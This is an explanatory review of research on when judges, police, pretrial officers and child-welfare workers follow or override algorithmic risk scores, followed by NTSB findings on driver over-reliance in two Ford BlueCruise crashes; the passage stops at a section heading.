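State averages hide large differences between judges. *Judging Risk*, by Garrett and Monahan, found that use of the Virginia tool varied widely and that surveyed judges disagreed about whether risk assessment belonged in sentencing.

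### Dane County: a randomized trial

*Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (Imai, Jiang and colleagues, 2020) describes the first randomized trial of a modern risk score in a working criminal court, in Dane County, Wisconsin. Court staff calculated the Public Safety Assessment for every case, but gave the result to the judge at the first hearing only if the case number ended in an even digit. A court employee assigned the numbers in sequence, so prosecutors could not steer a case into either group.

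All the judges' decisions also drew on a police officer's sworn account of the arrest. Sometimes the defense described the person's job, family and time in the area, and the prosecutor added details about the arrest or the criminal record. The judge could require a signature bond, which is a promise to return that costs nothing, or a cash bond. The tool's recommendation followed a simple rule:

- a signature bond if both six-point scores were 4 or lower and there was no violence flag
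- a large cash bond, of $1,000 or more, if there was a violence flag or either score was 6
- a small cash bond in all other cases

The analysis covers 1,891 first arrests from the trial's first 12 months, with two years of follow-up.

| | Judge did not see the score (943 cases) | Judge saw the score (948 cases) |
|---|---|---|
| Signature bond | 74.8% | 74.4% |
| Small cash bond | 14.0% | 13.7% |
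| Large cash bond | 11.2% | 11.9% |
| Missed court | 29.3% | 29.7% |
| New crime | 28.0% | 27.3% |
| New violent crime | 5.2% | 6.3% |

The two columns are almost the same. An early analysis by Imai and colleagues suggested that the scores made decisions more lenient for women and stricter for high-risk men. But Dyevre and Shahvaroughi summarize later results, from Imai and colleagues (2023) and Ben-Michael and colleagues (2025), in which the scores made no significant difference to judges' error rates for reoffending, across gender and race.

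Judges who saw the scores followed the recommendation 70% of the time. Judges who didn't see the scores made much the same decisions about people with similar scores, so most of the agreement would have happened anyway, mainly because the judges and the tool's designers think alike.

The null result makes a large average effect in Dane County very unlikely, but it does not rule out a small one. With about 945 cases in each group, the margin of error on the difference in signature bonds is about four percentage points either way, so the trial could have missed a change as small as the four-point rise in pretrial release in Kentucky.

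Ben-Michael and colleagues also used the trial to compare the judges' own decisions with what the tool would have done alone. The tool had a higher overall error rate for reoffending and more false positives, which here means recommending cash bail for people who would not have reoffended without it. In 2020, Imai and colleagues similarly thought the recommendations might be too severe unless a new crime is much worse than an unnecessary detention.

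In Kentucky, the tool's recommendations were far more lenient than the judges' decisions, but in Dane County they were harsher. Local officials choose the rule that turns scores into recommendations, which helps explain the difference. A low rate of agreement can therefore mean that judges doubt the forecast, or only that they dislike the rule.

### What happens when judges follow more recommendations

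*What Happens When Judges Follow the Recommendations* (Anwar, Engberg and colleagues, 2024), a study for the research organization RAND, examined cases in which a pretrial tool recommended release. Fifteen percent of judges followed that advice less than 40% of the time, and 22% followed it more than 70% of the time. Judges' ages, previous jobs and places of work helped predict who would follow it, but half of the variation between judges was not explained by anything the researchers could observe about them.

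Judges who most often followed the tool's advice released more than three times as many defendants as those who followed it least, yet recidivism did not differ between defendants assigned to the two groups. Racial disparities in detention were also smaller where judges followed the tool more. Anwar and colleagues conclude that the judges who followed it least could release more people without affecting public safety.

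This is encouraging, but it uses existing differences between judges to predict what would happen if judges changed their habits. The prediction assumes that the two groups have similar caseloads and that the reluctant judges would release the same kinds of people as their colleagues do. Judges who rejected a release recommendation often gave more weight than the tool to the defendant's criminal history and the seriousness of the charge. Both facts were already in the file, so these are mostly the ordinary disagreements about weighting that Grove and Meehl suspected, rather than "broken leg" cases, in which the judge knows a decisive fact that the tool lacks.

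The racial result also differs from those in Kentucky and Virginia, where disparities grew among some defendants or in some courts. Selective use may explain much of the difference. If judges accept lenient recommendations more readily for white defendants, disparities can grow even though the tool gives the same advice for the same score. A judge who accepts nearly every recommendation has little room to do this. But Stevenson and Doleac's 2019 simulations suggest, though not firmly, that even full compliance in Virginia would have slightly increased racial disparities, because Black defendants had higher scores.

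### How judges describe using a score

Interviews can help explain why a judge might usually agree with a tool without being influenced by it. For *The Intuitive-Override Model*, DeMichele, Comfort and colleagues interviewed judges in three cities that had adopted the PSA early. All saw some value in it, and they tended to call it one tool among many.

The most enthusiastic judges liked the tool because it summarized facts they already cared about, such as missed hearings, violent charges and recent convictions. They recommended it for younger and less experienced colleagues. In their own cases, they tended to see it as confirming a decision they had already reached. One thought it "fantastic" for judges who lack the confidence to go deeper, but saw no need to rely on it himself. In a court full of such judges, decisions would usually match the tool's recommendations even though the tool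 changed almost nothing, which is what happened in Dane County.

The judges also described when they would override the tool. One mentioned defendants with known mental health problems or a weapons charge, and said a judge's role was to "connect those dots that a pretrial services report does not understand". Several wanted more information in domestic violence cases, such as the victim's statement and any history of abuse. Another judge was more lenient than the tool towards people charged with public nuisance. They often cycle through the courts and miss hearings, so the tool scored them as very high risk and did not recommend release, which she thought counterproductive.

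Some of them found it hard to accept advice that contradicted their experience. One said it was difficult to release someone charged with a serious burglary, even when the data suggested that the person posed little risk. Others doubted that findings from elsewhere applied to their own city and wanted local figures, which was reasonable because the success rate for the same score can vary a lot between counties.

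One judge estimated that judges are right 50% of the time, the tool 60%, and the two together 80%. If that is correct, judges should want the tool and feel free to overrule it, but DeMichele and colleagues did not test the estimate, and the Dane County trial found no such gain from combining the two. The judges were also describing their own behavior, and they came from a small number of courts. People often can't tell what influenced them, as with the pilots who remembered cues that had never appeared.

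A judge may not see the tool's original recommendation, because in many courts pretrial officers complete the assessment and pass it on. These officers sometimes override the tool, and *Overriding (In)justice* (Riley, 2024) traced their overrides to personal, professional and organizational pressures. If the judge follows an officer's changed recommendation, a study that compares the judge's order only with that final recommendation will wrongly count the judge as following the tool.

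### Early laboratory studies

Before the Dane County results, much of the evidence on how people respond to a risk score came from experiments with members of the public. Green and Chen asked 554 online workers to each estimate how likely 25 real defendants were to be arrested or miss court before trial. A randomly chosen group also saw a tool's estimate. On average, this group's estimates were 61% of the way from the unaided group's to the tool's, so they gave the tool more weight than their own judgment. Seeing the tool's estimate made them more accurate, but still less accurate than the tool. The false positive rate was 17.7% for people working alone, 14.8% for people with the tool and 10.1% for the tool alone.

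Grgić-Hlača and colleagues (2019) seemed to find far less influence. Their participants predicted whether someone would be rearrested, saw the tool's prediction and could then change their answer. They changed it in only 7% of cases, according to Dyevre and Shahvaroughi.

The two results conflict less than they seem to. A person who raises an estimate from 20% to 35% has been influenced, but will probably still answer no. In *The Impact of Algorithmic Risk Assessments on Human Predictions*, Fogliato, Chouldechova and Lipton (2021) asked the same people for both a percentage and a yes-or-no prediction. Participants moved their percentages substantially toward the tool's estimate but rarely changed their yes-or-no predictions. The same may be true in courts, because a judge must choose one option or another, and a score can change the judge's sense of the risk without changing that choice.

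In Green and Chen's most widely discussed result, when the tool's estimate was higher than the unaided group's, participants moved 68% of the way toward it for Black defendants but 54% for white defendants. Fogliato and colleagues could not reproduce this difference. They also found that their participants spent a median of 10 seconds on each case, and that real sentencing decisions, unlike the participants' predictions, depended on the seriousness of the crime as well as the chance of rearrest. For racial patterns in particular, the court data from Kentucky and Virginia are better evidence than either experiment.

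### Spain: tools that staff rarely overrule

Two Spanish systems whose users are not judges show the opposite pattern. VioGén is the Interior Ministry's system for domestic violence cases. After a complaint, a police officer answers a standard set of questions about the suspect, the victim and their history. The system then assigns one of five risk levels, which determines how much protection the police provide. An officer can raise the level but cannot lower it. Officials say officers leave it unchanged about 95% of the time.

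RisCanvi, the Catalan prison service's tool, estimates a prisoner's risk of violent reoffending, among other things, and informs decisions about leave and parole. Staff depart from its result in roughly 3% of cases, according to press reports.

These numbers can't show on their own that people defer to algorithms, although they are often cited as proof. If officers change the level in 50 of 1,000 cases, they may have disagreed with the tool only those 50 times and acted on every disagreement, or they may have disagreed 300 times and given way in 250. The override rate is 5% either way. Dane County could distinguish these possibilities because it withheld the score from half of the cases, but neither Spanish figure comes with such a comparison.

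The rate is even harder to interpret because of how officers enter information. The PSA's nine factors come mostly from court records, while the VioGén level depends on an officer's answers to a set of questions. An officer who thinks a victim is in serious danger can let that belief influence an answer about, for example, the suspect's jealousy. The level then rises without a recorded override, so the statistics may miss a large effect of human judgment. Officers also can't lower a VioGén level, so the figures leave out every case in which an officer thought the level was too high.

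A low override rate limits how many errors staff can be catching. If a tool assigns the wrong risk level in 20% of cases and staff change the level in only 5%, they correct at most a quarter of the errors, leaving at least 15% of cases with the wrong level. This limit holds whatever the officers were thinking, but calculating it requires an independent estimate of how often the tool is wrong. That estimate is difficult to get when the tool's output determines who receives protection.

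### Is there over-reliance among judges?

Dyevre and Shahvaroughi conclude from research on courts that risk tools have had modest effects at most, and that the evidence does not suggest over-reliance. They cite the null result in Dane County, the high rates of override and the tool's falling influence in Virginia, and think these findings should ease fears of automation bias among judges.

The Dane County trial is the best support for the view that wrong scores cause few wrong decisions, since they can't cause many if seeing a score rarely changes a decision. The override rates are weaker support, because a judge who overrides 30% of recommendations could still be following bad ones among the other 70%.

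"Modest" also covers a wide range of results. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe a review by Viljoen and colleagues (2019) of 22 observational studies, which found that the odds of incarceration after a tool's adoption were 0.63 times the odds without it. If half of defendants had been incarcerated before, the share would fall to about 39%, which is not a small change. The better reason for caution is that more than half of those studies had a serious risk of bias, and Viljoen and colleagues rated the evidence as weak. Albright's estimate, that recommendations increased lenient bail by 30 to 40% in borderline cases, comes from a stronger design and is also hard to call modest. The judges may have been too strict before, so this increase isn't necessarily over-reliance, but it does show that a recommendation can change judges' decisions considerably, at least for a time.

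The Spanish figures concern police officers and prison staff, so they don't contradict the conclusion about judges. But they show why it would be a mistake to extend that conclusion to every official who uses a risk tool. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi note that the high-quality studies cover only a few tools, overwhelmingly in the United States.

### Why the rates differ

Time pressure alone can't explain why judges override their tools far more often than Spanish officers reportedly do, because judges at bail hearings often have only a few minutes per case. Hurried people fall back on whatever is easiest. For an experienced judge, that may be a habit such as setting bail according to the charge. For an officer completing a form, it may be accepting the risk level on the screen.

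The need to justify a change probably matters more, and Virginia offers a comparison. The cover sheet there gives judges two kinds of advice. One is the sentencing range that the guidelines recommend, and a judge who goes outside it must give written reasons. The other is the tick for diversion, which widens the acceptable range for a low-risk defendant. A judge who ignores the tick and imposes an ordinary jail term is still within the guidelines, and so doesn't have to explain the decision. Stevenson and Doleac report that judges stay within the guidelines in about 80% of cases but follow the recommendation to divert in fewer than half. The comparison is rough, because a range is easier to follow than a single recommendation, but it fits the idea that people follow advice more often when departing from it takes extra work.

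Professional independence may explain the largest differences. One judge told DeMichele and colleagues that the PSA was "just a tool" and that judges were "the definitive answer". Officers in a hierarchy have less independence. US immigration officers have almost never overridden their tool's recommendation to detain someone. Albright cites a 2024 study by Hausman, which found that release rates at the same agency fell by half after it removed recommendations to release. The tool's predictions changed at the same time, so removing the recommendations may not account for the whole drop, but no study of American courts has found judges responding as strongly to a tool.

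Virginia's judges are not fully independent of the legislature, which reappoints them every eight years and since 2009 has formally considered how well they comply with the guidelines. Compliance was around 80% before that change and stayed there. Judges may worry more about releasing someone who commits a notorious crime than about having a poor compliance record. In interviews with Stevenson and Doleac, many said that releasing someone who reoffends has worse consequences for a judge than detaining someone who wouldn't have reoffended.

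Virginia also introduced a tool for sex offenders, which could only increase the maximum recommended sentence, yet sentences became shorter on average after its adoption. Stevenson and Doleac suggest that a low score gave judges political cover to be lenient, since they could point to a second opinion if something went wrong. Police officers have the same kind of cover when they leave a VioGén level unchanged, but they take on personal responsibility if they change it.

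## When professionals override a risk score, are they right?

Override rates measure how often officials disagree with a tool, but not who is right. A direct check would be to count how often judges' decisions turned out better than the recommendations they overrode, but two obstacles make this much harder than it sounds.

### Missing outcomes and different priorities

If a judge detains a defendant whom the tool recommended releasing, nobody can observe whether that person would have returned to court. Researchers call this the *selective labels* problem, because the outcome (the "label") exists only for defendants whom judges release.

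If judges had good reasons for choosing whom to detain, we can't assume that detained people would have behaved like released people with the same score. That assumption would make good overrides look like mistakes. Stevenson and Doleac's simulation for Virginia has the same problem.

The other obstacle, *omitted payoffs*, would remain even if every outcome were known. A judge can share the tool's forecast and still weigh the harms differently. If the only aim is to minimize harm, detention is justified when

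chance of an offense × harm of a missed offense > chance of no offense × harm of a needless detention

If a missed offense counts *k* times as much as a needless detention, detention and release have equal expected harm when the risk of an offense is 1/(1 + *k*). Detention is therefore justified above a 50% risk if the two errors count equally, and above 25% if a missed offense counts three times as much.

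Suppose 100 defendants each have a 35% risk of offending if released. A tool that weights both kinds of error equally recommends releasing them all, while a judge who gives missed offenses triple weight detains them all. By the judge's weights, detention is the better choice, because 35 missed offenses count as 105 (35 × 3) and 65 needless detentions count as only 65. An unweighted count can still make the judge look worse, with 65 errors instead of 35. Outcome data can't settle this disagreement, because it is about how to weight the errors rather than about the forecast.

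### Strict and lenient judges

In some courts, the judge who hears a case depends largely on who is on duty, so assignment is nearly random and judges get similar mixes of defendants. Some judges release many more people than others, and researchers can use this difference to help estimate how detained defendants would have behaved if released.

In a hypothetical example, two judges each hear 1,000 similar cases. The lenient judge releases 900 people, of whom 135 miss court. The strict judge releases 800, of whom 112 miss court. By detaining 100 more people, the strict judge prevents about 23 missed hearings. A researcher can use an algorithm to pick 100 people to detain from the lenient judge's 900. If 45 of those 100 missed court, detaining them would have prevented nearly twice as many missed hearings as the strict judge did. The researcher knows how many of the 100 missed court because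 the lenient judge released all 900.

This method can't cover people whom even the most lenient judges detain. Researchers have to make assumptions about them and check whether the conclusions change.

In *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2018) used differences in leniency among New York City judges to compare their decisions with those of a machine-learning algorithm. They studied bail because the law limits what a judge may consider, so judges are less likely to be pursuing goals the algorithm leaves out. According to Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, the simulations showed that following the algorithm could reduce crime by up to 24.7% with no change in jailing, or jailing by up to 41.9% with no increase in crime. "Crime" mostly means missing court. The gains remained even if judges were being lenient to defendants with jobs or spouses, and the algorithm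 could achieve them while also reducing racial disparities.

The judges tended to err by releasing high-risk people whose current charge was minor and treating low-risk people as dangerous when the charge was serious. Stricter judges detained additional people from across the whole range of predicted risk, not just the next-riskiest defendants. A model trained to imitate the judges' decisions did better than the judges, as Goldberg's equations did with psychologists, which suggests that inconsistency was part of the problem.

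These results are strong evidence that bail judges could predict better, but only indirect evidence about overrides, because the judges weren't shown this algorithm's recommendations. The simulated gains also assume that every judge follows every recommendation, and no court has come close to that.

### Mistakes that no threshold can excuse

The New York comparison still assumes that judges have broadly similar priorities and private information. Rambachan (2024), in *Identifying Prediction Mistakes in Observational Data*, developed a test that needs weaker assumptions. It can be used to find decisions that no consistent set of priorities could justify, even if the judge had information missing from the data.

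Suppose a judge releases some people from a high-risk group, and 40% of them miss court. The same judge detains some people from a low-risk group, of whom at most 25% would have missed court, based on what happened when lenient judges released similar defendants. The releases make sense only if the judge's threshold for detention is at least 40%, but a judge with that threshold would have released the people from the low-risk group too. Private information can't explain the inconsistency, because the judge had already used it to decide whom to release and detain, and both percentages describe the people chosen.

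A judge may reasonably have different thresholds for different kinds of defendants, such as a higher one for the young. Rambachan therefore makes the comparison among defendants who share the characteristics that might affect the judge's priorities. Some assumption like this is unavoidable, because if every recorded fact could change the threshold, any pattern of decisions could be rational.

Rambachan and Ludwig (2024), in *Empirical Analysis of Prediction Mistakes in New York City Pretrial Data*, tested the 25 judges with the most cases between November 2008 and November 2013, who together decided 243,118 cases in the sample. At least 20% of them (five judges) made systematic mistakes about who would miss court, if judges' priorities are allowed to vary with a defendant's race and age. The figure rises to 32% if priorities may instead vary with race and whether the charge is a felony.

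The 20% is a minimum because the other judges may also make mistakes, even though their decisions are consistent with some set of priorities and private knowledge. The estimate also depends on what we assume judges are trying to prevent. It rises to at least 64% if we assume they want to avoid either a missed hearing or a new arrest and treat the two alike. It falls back to at least 20% if they may weigh missed hearings, nonviolent arrests and violent arrests separately. An analyst who assumes the wrong priorities can therefore mistake a judge's different priorities for prediction errors.

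Sympathy that isn't in the records could also skew the test's results in some cases. If single parents miss court more often because of childcare, a judge who releases them for their children's sake is releasing riskier people on purpose.

The clearest mistakes all involved defendants in the lowest or highest fifth of predicted risk. The judges who made them reacted too little to the difference between very safe and very risky people. Every judge passed the test in the middle of the range, though it is harder to fail there because the groups differ less in risk. The pattern fits the break-even arithmetic for broken-leg exceptions, since only a very informative fact can overturn a forecast that is already close to certain.

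Rambachan's study also suggests that a tool could be more useful if judges deferred to it only for some decisions. The 2022 version simulated replacing the decisions of judges who made systematic mistakes with those of an algorithm. Replacing only their decisions about defendants at very high or very low risk was never worse than leaving them alone, and it improved the worst-case result by up to 20% on a measure that combines missed hearings and detention. Replacing all their decisions could make the worst case up to 25% worse, depending on how heavily the measure weighted needless detention.

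### A city where judges could overrule the tool

*Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) provides the most direct evidence on overrides. It examines 37,855 cases heard by 62 judges between October 16, 2016 and March 16, 2020 in a large mid-Atlantic city, one of the first places in the United States to adopt a pretrial risk tool.

Judges there received a report with a recommendation and two scores from 1 to 6, one for the risk of missing court and one for the risk of a new arrest. The tool recommended detention for anyone who scored 6 for a new arrest, about 16% of defendants, and some form of release for everyone else. Judges detained 12% of the people the tool recommended releasing and released 54% of those it recommended detaining. Overall, they overrode the tool in 18% of cases.

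The setting reduces both obstacles. Judges took turns on duty, so each got a similar mix of cases. The law required them to consider only the risk of *pretrial misconduct*, meaning a missed hearing or a new arrest. They usually decided from the written report before the hearing, so the researchers could see most of what the judges knew.

Angelova and colleagues compared each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate, so that differences in strictness would not affect the result. If a judge released 80% of defendants, they asked how many people would have committed misconduct if the judge had instead released the 80% with the lowest scores. A judge who was stricter than the tool's designers but ranked defendants in the same order would match the algorithm exactly, and only a judge who ranked them differently could do better or worse.

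This comparison requires outcomes for some people whom judges detained. Angelova and colleagues took everyone whose score was below a given cutoff and plotted each judge's misconduct rate against the share of that group the judge released. They then extended the line to a release rate of 100%, where no outcomes would be missing, and repeated this for a range of cutoffs. Some judges released nearly everyone with a low score, so they often didn't have to extend the line far.

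About 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm. On average, misconduct among the people they released was 2.4 percentage points higher than it would have been under the algorithm, an increase of about 15%. The rest did better, but the 90% figure has a margin of error of about 12 points, so their share could be close to zero or as high as a fifth.

Angelova and colleagues also estimate that 69% of the judges did worse than if they had released the same number of people at random. This figure is much less certain, with a margin of error of about 28 points. It depends on an estimate that 14.7% of all defendants would have committed misconduct if everyone had been released, compared with 15.9% of those the judges did release. Releasing everyone would still have led to more misconduct in total, about 147 cases per 1,000 defendants instead of 132. But the two rates imply that only about 9%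 of the detained defendants would have committed misconduct, which would mean the judges detained the safer people. Because the 14.7% estimate is uncertain, the rate for detained defendants could be anywhere from zero to about 20%, so the judges may have had some ability to pick out risky defendants.

The main result holds under several checks. When Angelova and colleagues weighted each kind of misconduct by its estimated cost to society, 91% of judges did worse than the algorithm. A more sophisticated machine-learning model did better than 95% of judges, although it reduced misconduct by only 0.4 percentage points compared with the simple points score. Judges who did well in the first half of their cases also tended to do well in the second half, with a correlation of 0.64 after adjusting for noise, so the differences between judges were not just luck.

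### What the better judges did differently

The data were too noisy to identify which judges beat the algorithm, so Angelova and colleagues divided them into two looser groups. They called judges "low-skill" if there was at least a 90% chance that they did worse than the algorithm, and "high-skill" otherwise. A judge with an 85% chance of doing worse counts as high-skill, so this group isn't the same as the 10% who did better. As a group, though, the high-skill judges had misconduct rates 1.5 points below the algorithm's, while the low-skill judges' rates were 3.5 points above it.

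High-skill judges and the rest overrode the tool at similar rates, at similar scores and for defendants who looked alike in the data the tool used. A judge's sex, race, political affiliation and years of experience didn't predict which group they were in. Only a background in police work did, with former officers about 25 percentage points less likely to be high-skill.

The groups differed more in how they used private information. The low-skill judges were less willing than the high-skill judges to release people who had an out-of-state address or no telephone number, though neither fact strongly predicted misconduct. They were more willing to release people charged with violence against an adult, or people for whom a pretrial officer had noted an aggravating factor, such as a threat to a victim, even though both of those facts did predict misconduct.

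Such habits explain only a small part of the low-skill judges' poor results. Angelova and colleagues built a model that predicted these judges' decisions from everything recorded in the reports. If the judges had always decided as the model predicted, they would have been about 1 point above the algorithm instead of 3.5. The remaining 2.5 points came from departures that the recorded information could not explain, which suggests that the judges were inconsistent more than that they consistently misjudged who is dangerous.

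One source of inconsistency seems to have been hearing the case of a person arrested for a homicide or other very serious violent felony while on pretrial release. A judge can learn almost nothing about the next defendant from such a case. Yet over the next four shifts, the low-skill judges' release rate fell by 5.6 percentage points, while the high-skill judges' rate barely changed. The decline was mainly among people the tool rated low-risk, and misconduct among those released didn't fall detectably. Across all judges, the release rate fell by 10 points for nonwhite defendants but by less than 1 for white defendants. The effect had faded by the fourth shift.

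The overall reaction is well supported, but the difference between the groups is less certain. Each group's estimate has a margin of error of more than four points, so the difference falls just short of the usual standard for statistical significance.

The high-skill judges' advantage is harder to explain. The facts in the written reports account for almost none of it, even though judges usually decided from those reports. Among the 28 judges who answered a survey, the high-skill group said they gave more weight to mental health, drug use and financial resources, while the low-skill group said they gave more weight to race. These answers partly match the court records, which show that high-skill judges were about 10 percentage points less likely to require money bail, and more likely to order supervision or conditions related to drugs and alcohol.

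If supervision or treatment makes defendants less likely to miss court or be arrested, then some of the high-skill judges' success came from changing what defendants did rather than predicting it better. That would still be a good reason to let these judges override the tool, but it would not show that they could tell when its forecasts were wrong.

Ten percent of 62 judges is about six people, all in one city, so Dyevre and Shahvaroughi rightly treat the evidence on what set them apart as suggestive. The city's procedures may also have made it unusually hard for judges to decide well. Hearings took place by video and generally lasted less than five minutes, judges typically asked the defendant nothing, and prosecutors almost never attended. Judges may learn more when they hear from more people. In Dane County, where prosecutors and defense lawyers spoke at hearings, judges on their own made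 fewer errors than they would have by following the tool's recommendations.

### Overrides by pretrial and probation officers

Pretrial officers in the same city, like judges, sometimes disagreed with the tool. They could recommend overriding it if a supervisor agreed, and did so in about 8% of cases. Nearly all of these recommendations were to detain someone whom the tool would have released.

The officers had some basis for this, since the aggravating factors they noted did predict misconduct. But as with the theory about Jones's mother, a fact can be informative and still be too weak to justify an override. Overrides that only raise scores also can't correct scores that are already too high.

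Probation allows a clearer test of such overrides than bail does, because most people on probation live in the community whatever their risk level, so their outcomes aren't missing. Suppose a tool rates 1,000 people as low risk and 1,000 as moderate risk, and that 10% of the low group and 25% of the moderate group reoffend. Officers then move 100 people from low to moderate. If about 25 of the 100 reoffend, the officers were right to move them. If only 10 do, the overrides have added no accuracy, and 100 people get closer supervision unnecessarily. The moderate group's rate also falls to 23.6%, so the risk levels separate people slightly less well. Closer supervision can still distort the test, because it can prevent offenses or help officers detect more of them.

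Gottfredson and Moriarty, in *Clinical Versus Actuarial Judgments in Criminal Justice Decisions*, argue that probation officers should keep some discretion even though formulas almost always predict better. One of their reasons is the familiar one that no formula includes certain rare events. They also cite a 2005 study of violence among offenders, which compared several tools with a guide called the HCR-20. A professional using the guide rates a fixed list of risk factors and then makes a final judgment, and these judgments predicted violence as well as the formulas did. This supports structured judgment, in which everyone considers the same relevant facts, but not letting an officer change a formula's result based on an impression. Gottfredson and Moriarty themselves warn that justice officials tend to concentrate on information that doesn't predict reoffending.

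Like the Spanish police who answer VioGén's questions, pretrial officers can influence a score without recording an override. Riley interviewed 74 people who work in pretrial systems, most of them in Virginia, where officers must give the court a written reason for a formal override but not for their judgments about what to enter in the form. Virginia's tool asks whether a defendant is employed, which the manual defines as working at least 20 hours a week or being a primary caregiver. One officer told Riley he didn't care whether the work was on the books, because he thought the point was how people spent their time. A colleague who insisted on pay stubs could give the same defendant a different score.

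### When the score itself was wrong

A technical fault in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, created a rare test of whether staff follow a plainly mistaken score. Workers at the county's child-welfare hotline decide which reports of abuse or neglect to investigate. In August 2016, the county began showing them a score from 1 to 20, based on county records, for the risk that a child would later be removed from home or be the subject of another report. If the risk of removal was high enough, the screen showed a "mandatory" label, and a worker needed a supervisor's approval to skip the investigation.

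The county later found that some data had reached the tool incorrectly, often as zeros, so some scores were wrong. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) compares the scores workers saw with the scores the tool should have produced. Its data include 11,802 reports from before and after the launch, excluding those the law required the county to investigate.

Workers investigated 66% of the reports that carried the mandatory label, but only 57% of those that carried it by mistake. They were better at compensating for scores that were too low. Among reports with a displayed score of 11 to 15, they investigated almost 60% of those whose score should have been higher and about 30% of the rest. Investigators opened a case for more than half of the underestimated reports they looked into, compared with 15% of the others, so the extra investigations seem to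 have been worthwhile.

The workers hadn't ignored the tool altogether. The share of reports they investigated among those whose correct score was high rose from 58% before its launch to 71% afterward. But a worker who never looked at the score would also have investigated more of the underestimated reports, because those families' records and the calls about them looked more worrying. The study therefore shows that wrong scores often didn't mislead workers, but it doesn't show that workers noticed the errors. Workers still investigated 57% of the reports mistakenly labeled mandatory, well above the overall rate of about 45%, though some of those reports may have warranted investigation for other reasons.

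A score counted as wrong only if it differed from what the same tool would have produced with the right data, so the result also does not show that human judgment is better than a working algorithm. The workers were correcting for bad inputs, whereas the judges in the mid-Atlantic city were mostly disputing forecasts based on good data.

De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest several reasons the workers did well. They had heard the call, and they could look up the family's history in the county's own system, where the data were still correct. They had also learned to make these decisions before the tool existed. The study couldn't test which of these mattered. If the earlier training did, workers hired after the tool's launch may be worse at catching the next fault.

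### When an override is likely to help

Overrides seem most likely to help when the person has relevant information that the tool lacks. The hotline workers could learn the facts from another source. Most of the bail judges had only a short report, and much of the information it contained beyond the score was distracting. A judge who finds that a defendant's record includes someone else's conviction has independent information, as the hotline workers did, and has a much better reason to override than a judge who is uneasy about an out-of-state address.

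Professionals also need to learn which of their reasons for overriding a tool are sound, but bail decisions give judges poor feedback. A judge who releases someone against the tool's advice may hear about it if that person is arrested, but a judge who detains someone needlessly never finds out, because no one can observe what that person would have done if released. This one-sided feedback may help explain why judges didn't get better at overriding with experience. Angelova and colleagues suggest regularly telling judges about the characteristics of released defendants who went on to commit misconduct. That could help judges learn which information outside the tool matters, but only if they also hear about similar defendants who were released and caused no trouble.

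Restraint about which facts to act on also matters. The high-skill judges overrode the score as often as their colleagues, but they seem to have resisted being swayed by vivid but irrelevant facts. A limit on the number of overrides would therefore constrain them as much as the others.

Even so, a court that can't tell which of its judges are high-skill would lose little by asking them all to follow the tool. If the averages for the two groups are weighted by caseload, the high-skill judges handled about 22% of cases. Making every judge follow the algorithm would lower misconduct among released defendants by 2.4 percentage points, while making only the low-skill judges follow it would lower misconduct by about 2.7. Knowing whose judgment to trust would therefore gain the court only about 0.3 points, unless it could also teach the other judges to do what the better ones do.

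## When do drivers trust vehicle automation too much, and when too little?

Some cars record where the driver is looking, whereas court files seldom show what a judge was paying attention to before a decision. When two Fords in hands-free mode hit stationary vehicles in early 2024, a camera on each steering column was tracking the driver's eyes. The NTSB, which investigates US transport accidents but can only recommend changes, used these data in its March 2026 report to assess how much the drivers had been relying on their cars.

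### San Antonio

On the evening of February 24, 2024, a 44-year-old man was driving home to Houston on Interstate 10 in a Ford Mustang Mach-E. BlueCruise, Ford's partial driving automation, was steering and holding about 75 mph while he followed the car's directions to a charging station. A Honda was stopped in his lane, probably with some of its rear lights on. The road was straight, dry and lit, with little traffic, and he had a clear view of the Honda for about 1,300 feet, or 12 seconds. A driver ahead of him saw it and changed lanes. Neither he nor his car braked or steered away. The Ford hit the Honda at 74.7 mph, and the Honda's driver died.

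The Ford had twice sounded a chime and shown a message telling him to look at the road, 29 seconds and 8 seconds before the crash. At the second alert, the Honda was still almost 900 feet away. Hard braking from that speed takes a little over 200 feet, and a driver who needs two seconds to react covers another 220, so he had room to stop. The camera data show where he looked in the last five seconds. (The distances assume a steady 74.7 mph.)

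| Looking at | Duration | Distance to the Honda when the glance began |
|---|---|---|
| Center screen | 1.4 seconds | 548 feet |
| Road | 0.4 seconds | 395 feet |
| Center screen | 1.6 seconds | 351 feet |
| Road | 0.4 seconds | 175 feet |
| Center screen | 1.0 second | 131 feet |
| Road | 0.2 seconds | 22 feet |

He watched the road for one second in total. If he had recognized the danger at 395 feet and braked hard within 1.5 seconds, he could barely have stopped in time. If he had taken 2 seconds, he would have hit the Honda at about 30 mph. Both reaction times are realistic. In a simulator experiment by Horrey and Wickens, which the NTSB cites, drivers who had glanced inside the car for less than 1.1 seconds took an average of 1.5 seconds to respond to a sudden hazard, and none of them crashed. After glances of more than 1.6 seconds, drivers took an average of 2 seconds to respond, and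 some crashed.

The driver told police that he "saw a black thing, and that's about all". According to Ford's notes of a later conversation, he said he had definitely been paying attention to the road, and he may have believed it.

The NTSB attributes the crash to distraction that stemmed from over-reliance on BlueCruise. The driver had owned the car from new, had driven it nearly 12,000 miles and seemed to understand BlueCruise, so ignorance of the system is an unlikely explanation. Drivers of ordinary cars look at navigation screens too, and he might have been distracted even if he had been steering. But several on-road studies that the NTSB cites found that drivers use phones and screens more, and look away for longer, with partial automation on than when they drive themselves.

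### Philadelphia

The Philadelphia crash, eight days later, is weaker evidence about automation because so much else went wrong. At 3:16 a.m. a 23-year-old woman was driving through a work zone on Interstate 95 at about 72 mph, 27 mph over the limit, with BlueCruise in hands-free mode. A man's car had broken down in the left lane, and another driver had stopped behind it to help. She hit the stopped cars without braking, and both men died.

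The NTSB estimates that her blood alcohol level was 0.14 to 0.19 g/dL, about twice the 0.08 at which Pennsylvania presumes impairment. A blood test also found cannabis. The driver-facing camera's only photograph, taken two seconds before impact, shows her holding what looks like a phone at the top of the steering wheel. Because the road curved, she could have seen the stopped cars for about 5 seconds at her speed, compared with nearly 8 seconds at the speed limit. A car that swerved around them just ahead of her may have hidden them for part of that time.

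Automation contributed to this crash by keeping the car in its lane at a steady speed while the driver attended to something else, though an impaired, speeding driver with a phone could have had the same crash in any car. The NTSB also faults Ford for not properly linking BlueCruise to the system that reads speed limits from signs and maps. Drivers could use BlueCruise with that system off, and even with it on they could set a speed 20 mph over the limit.

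### How the monitoring system missed both drivers

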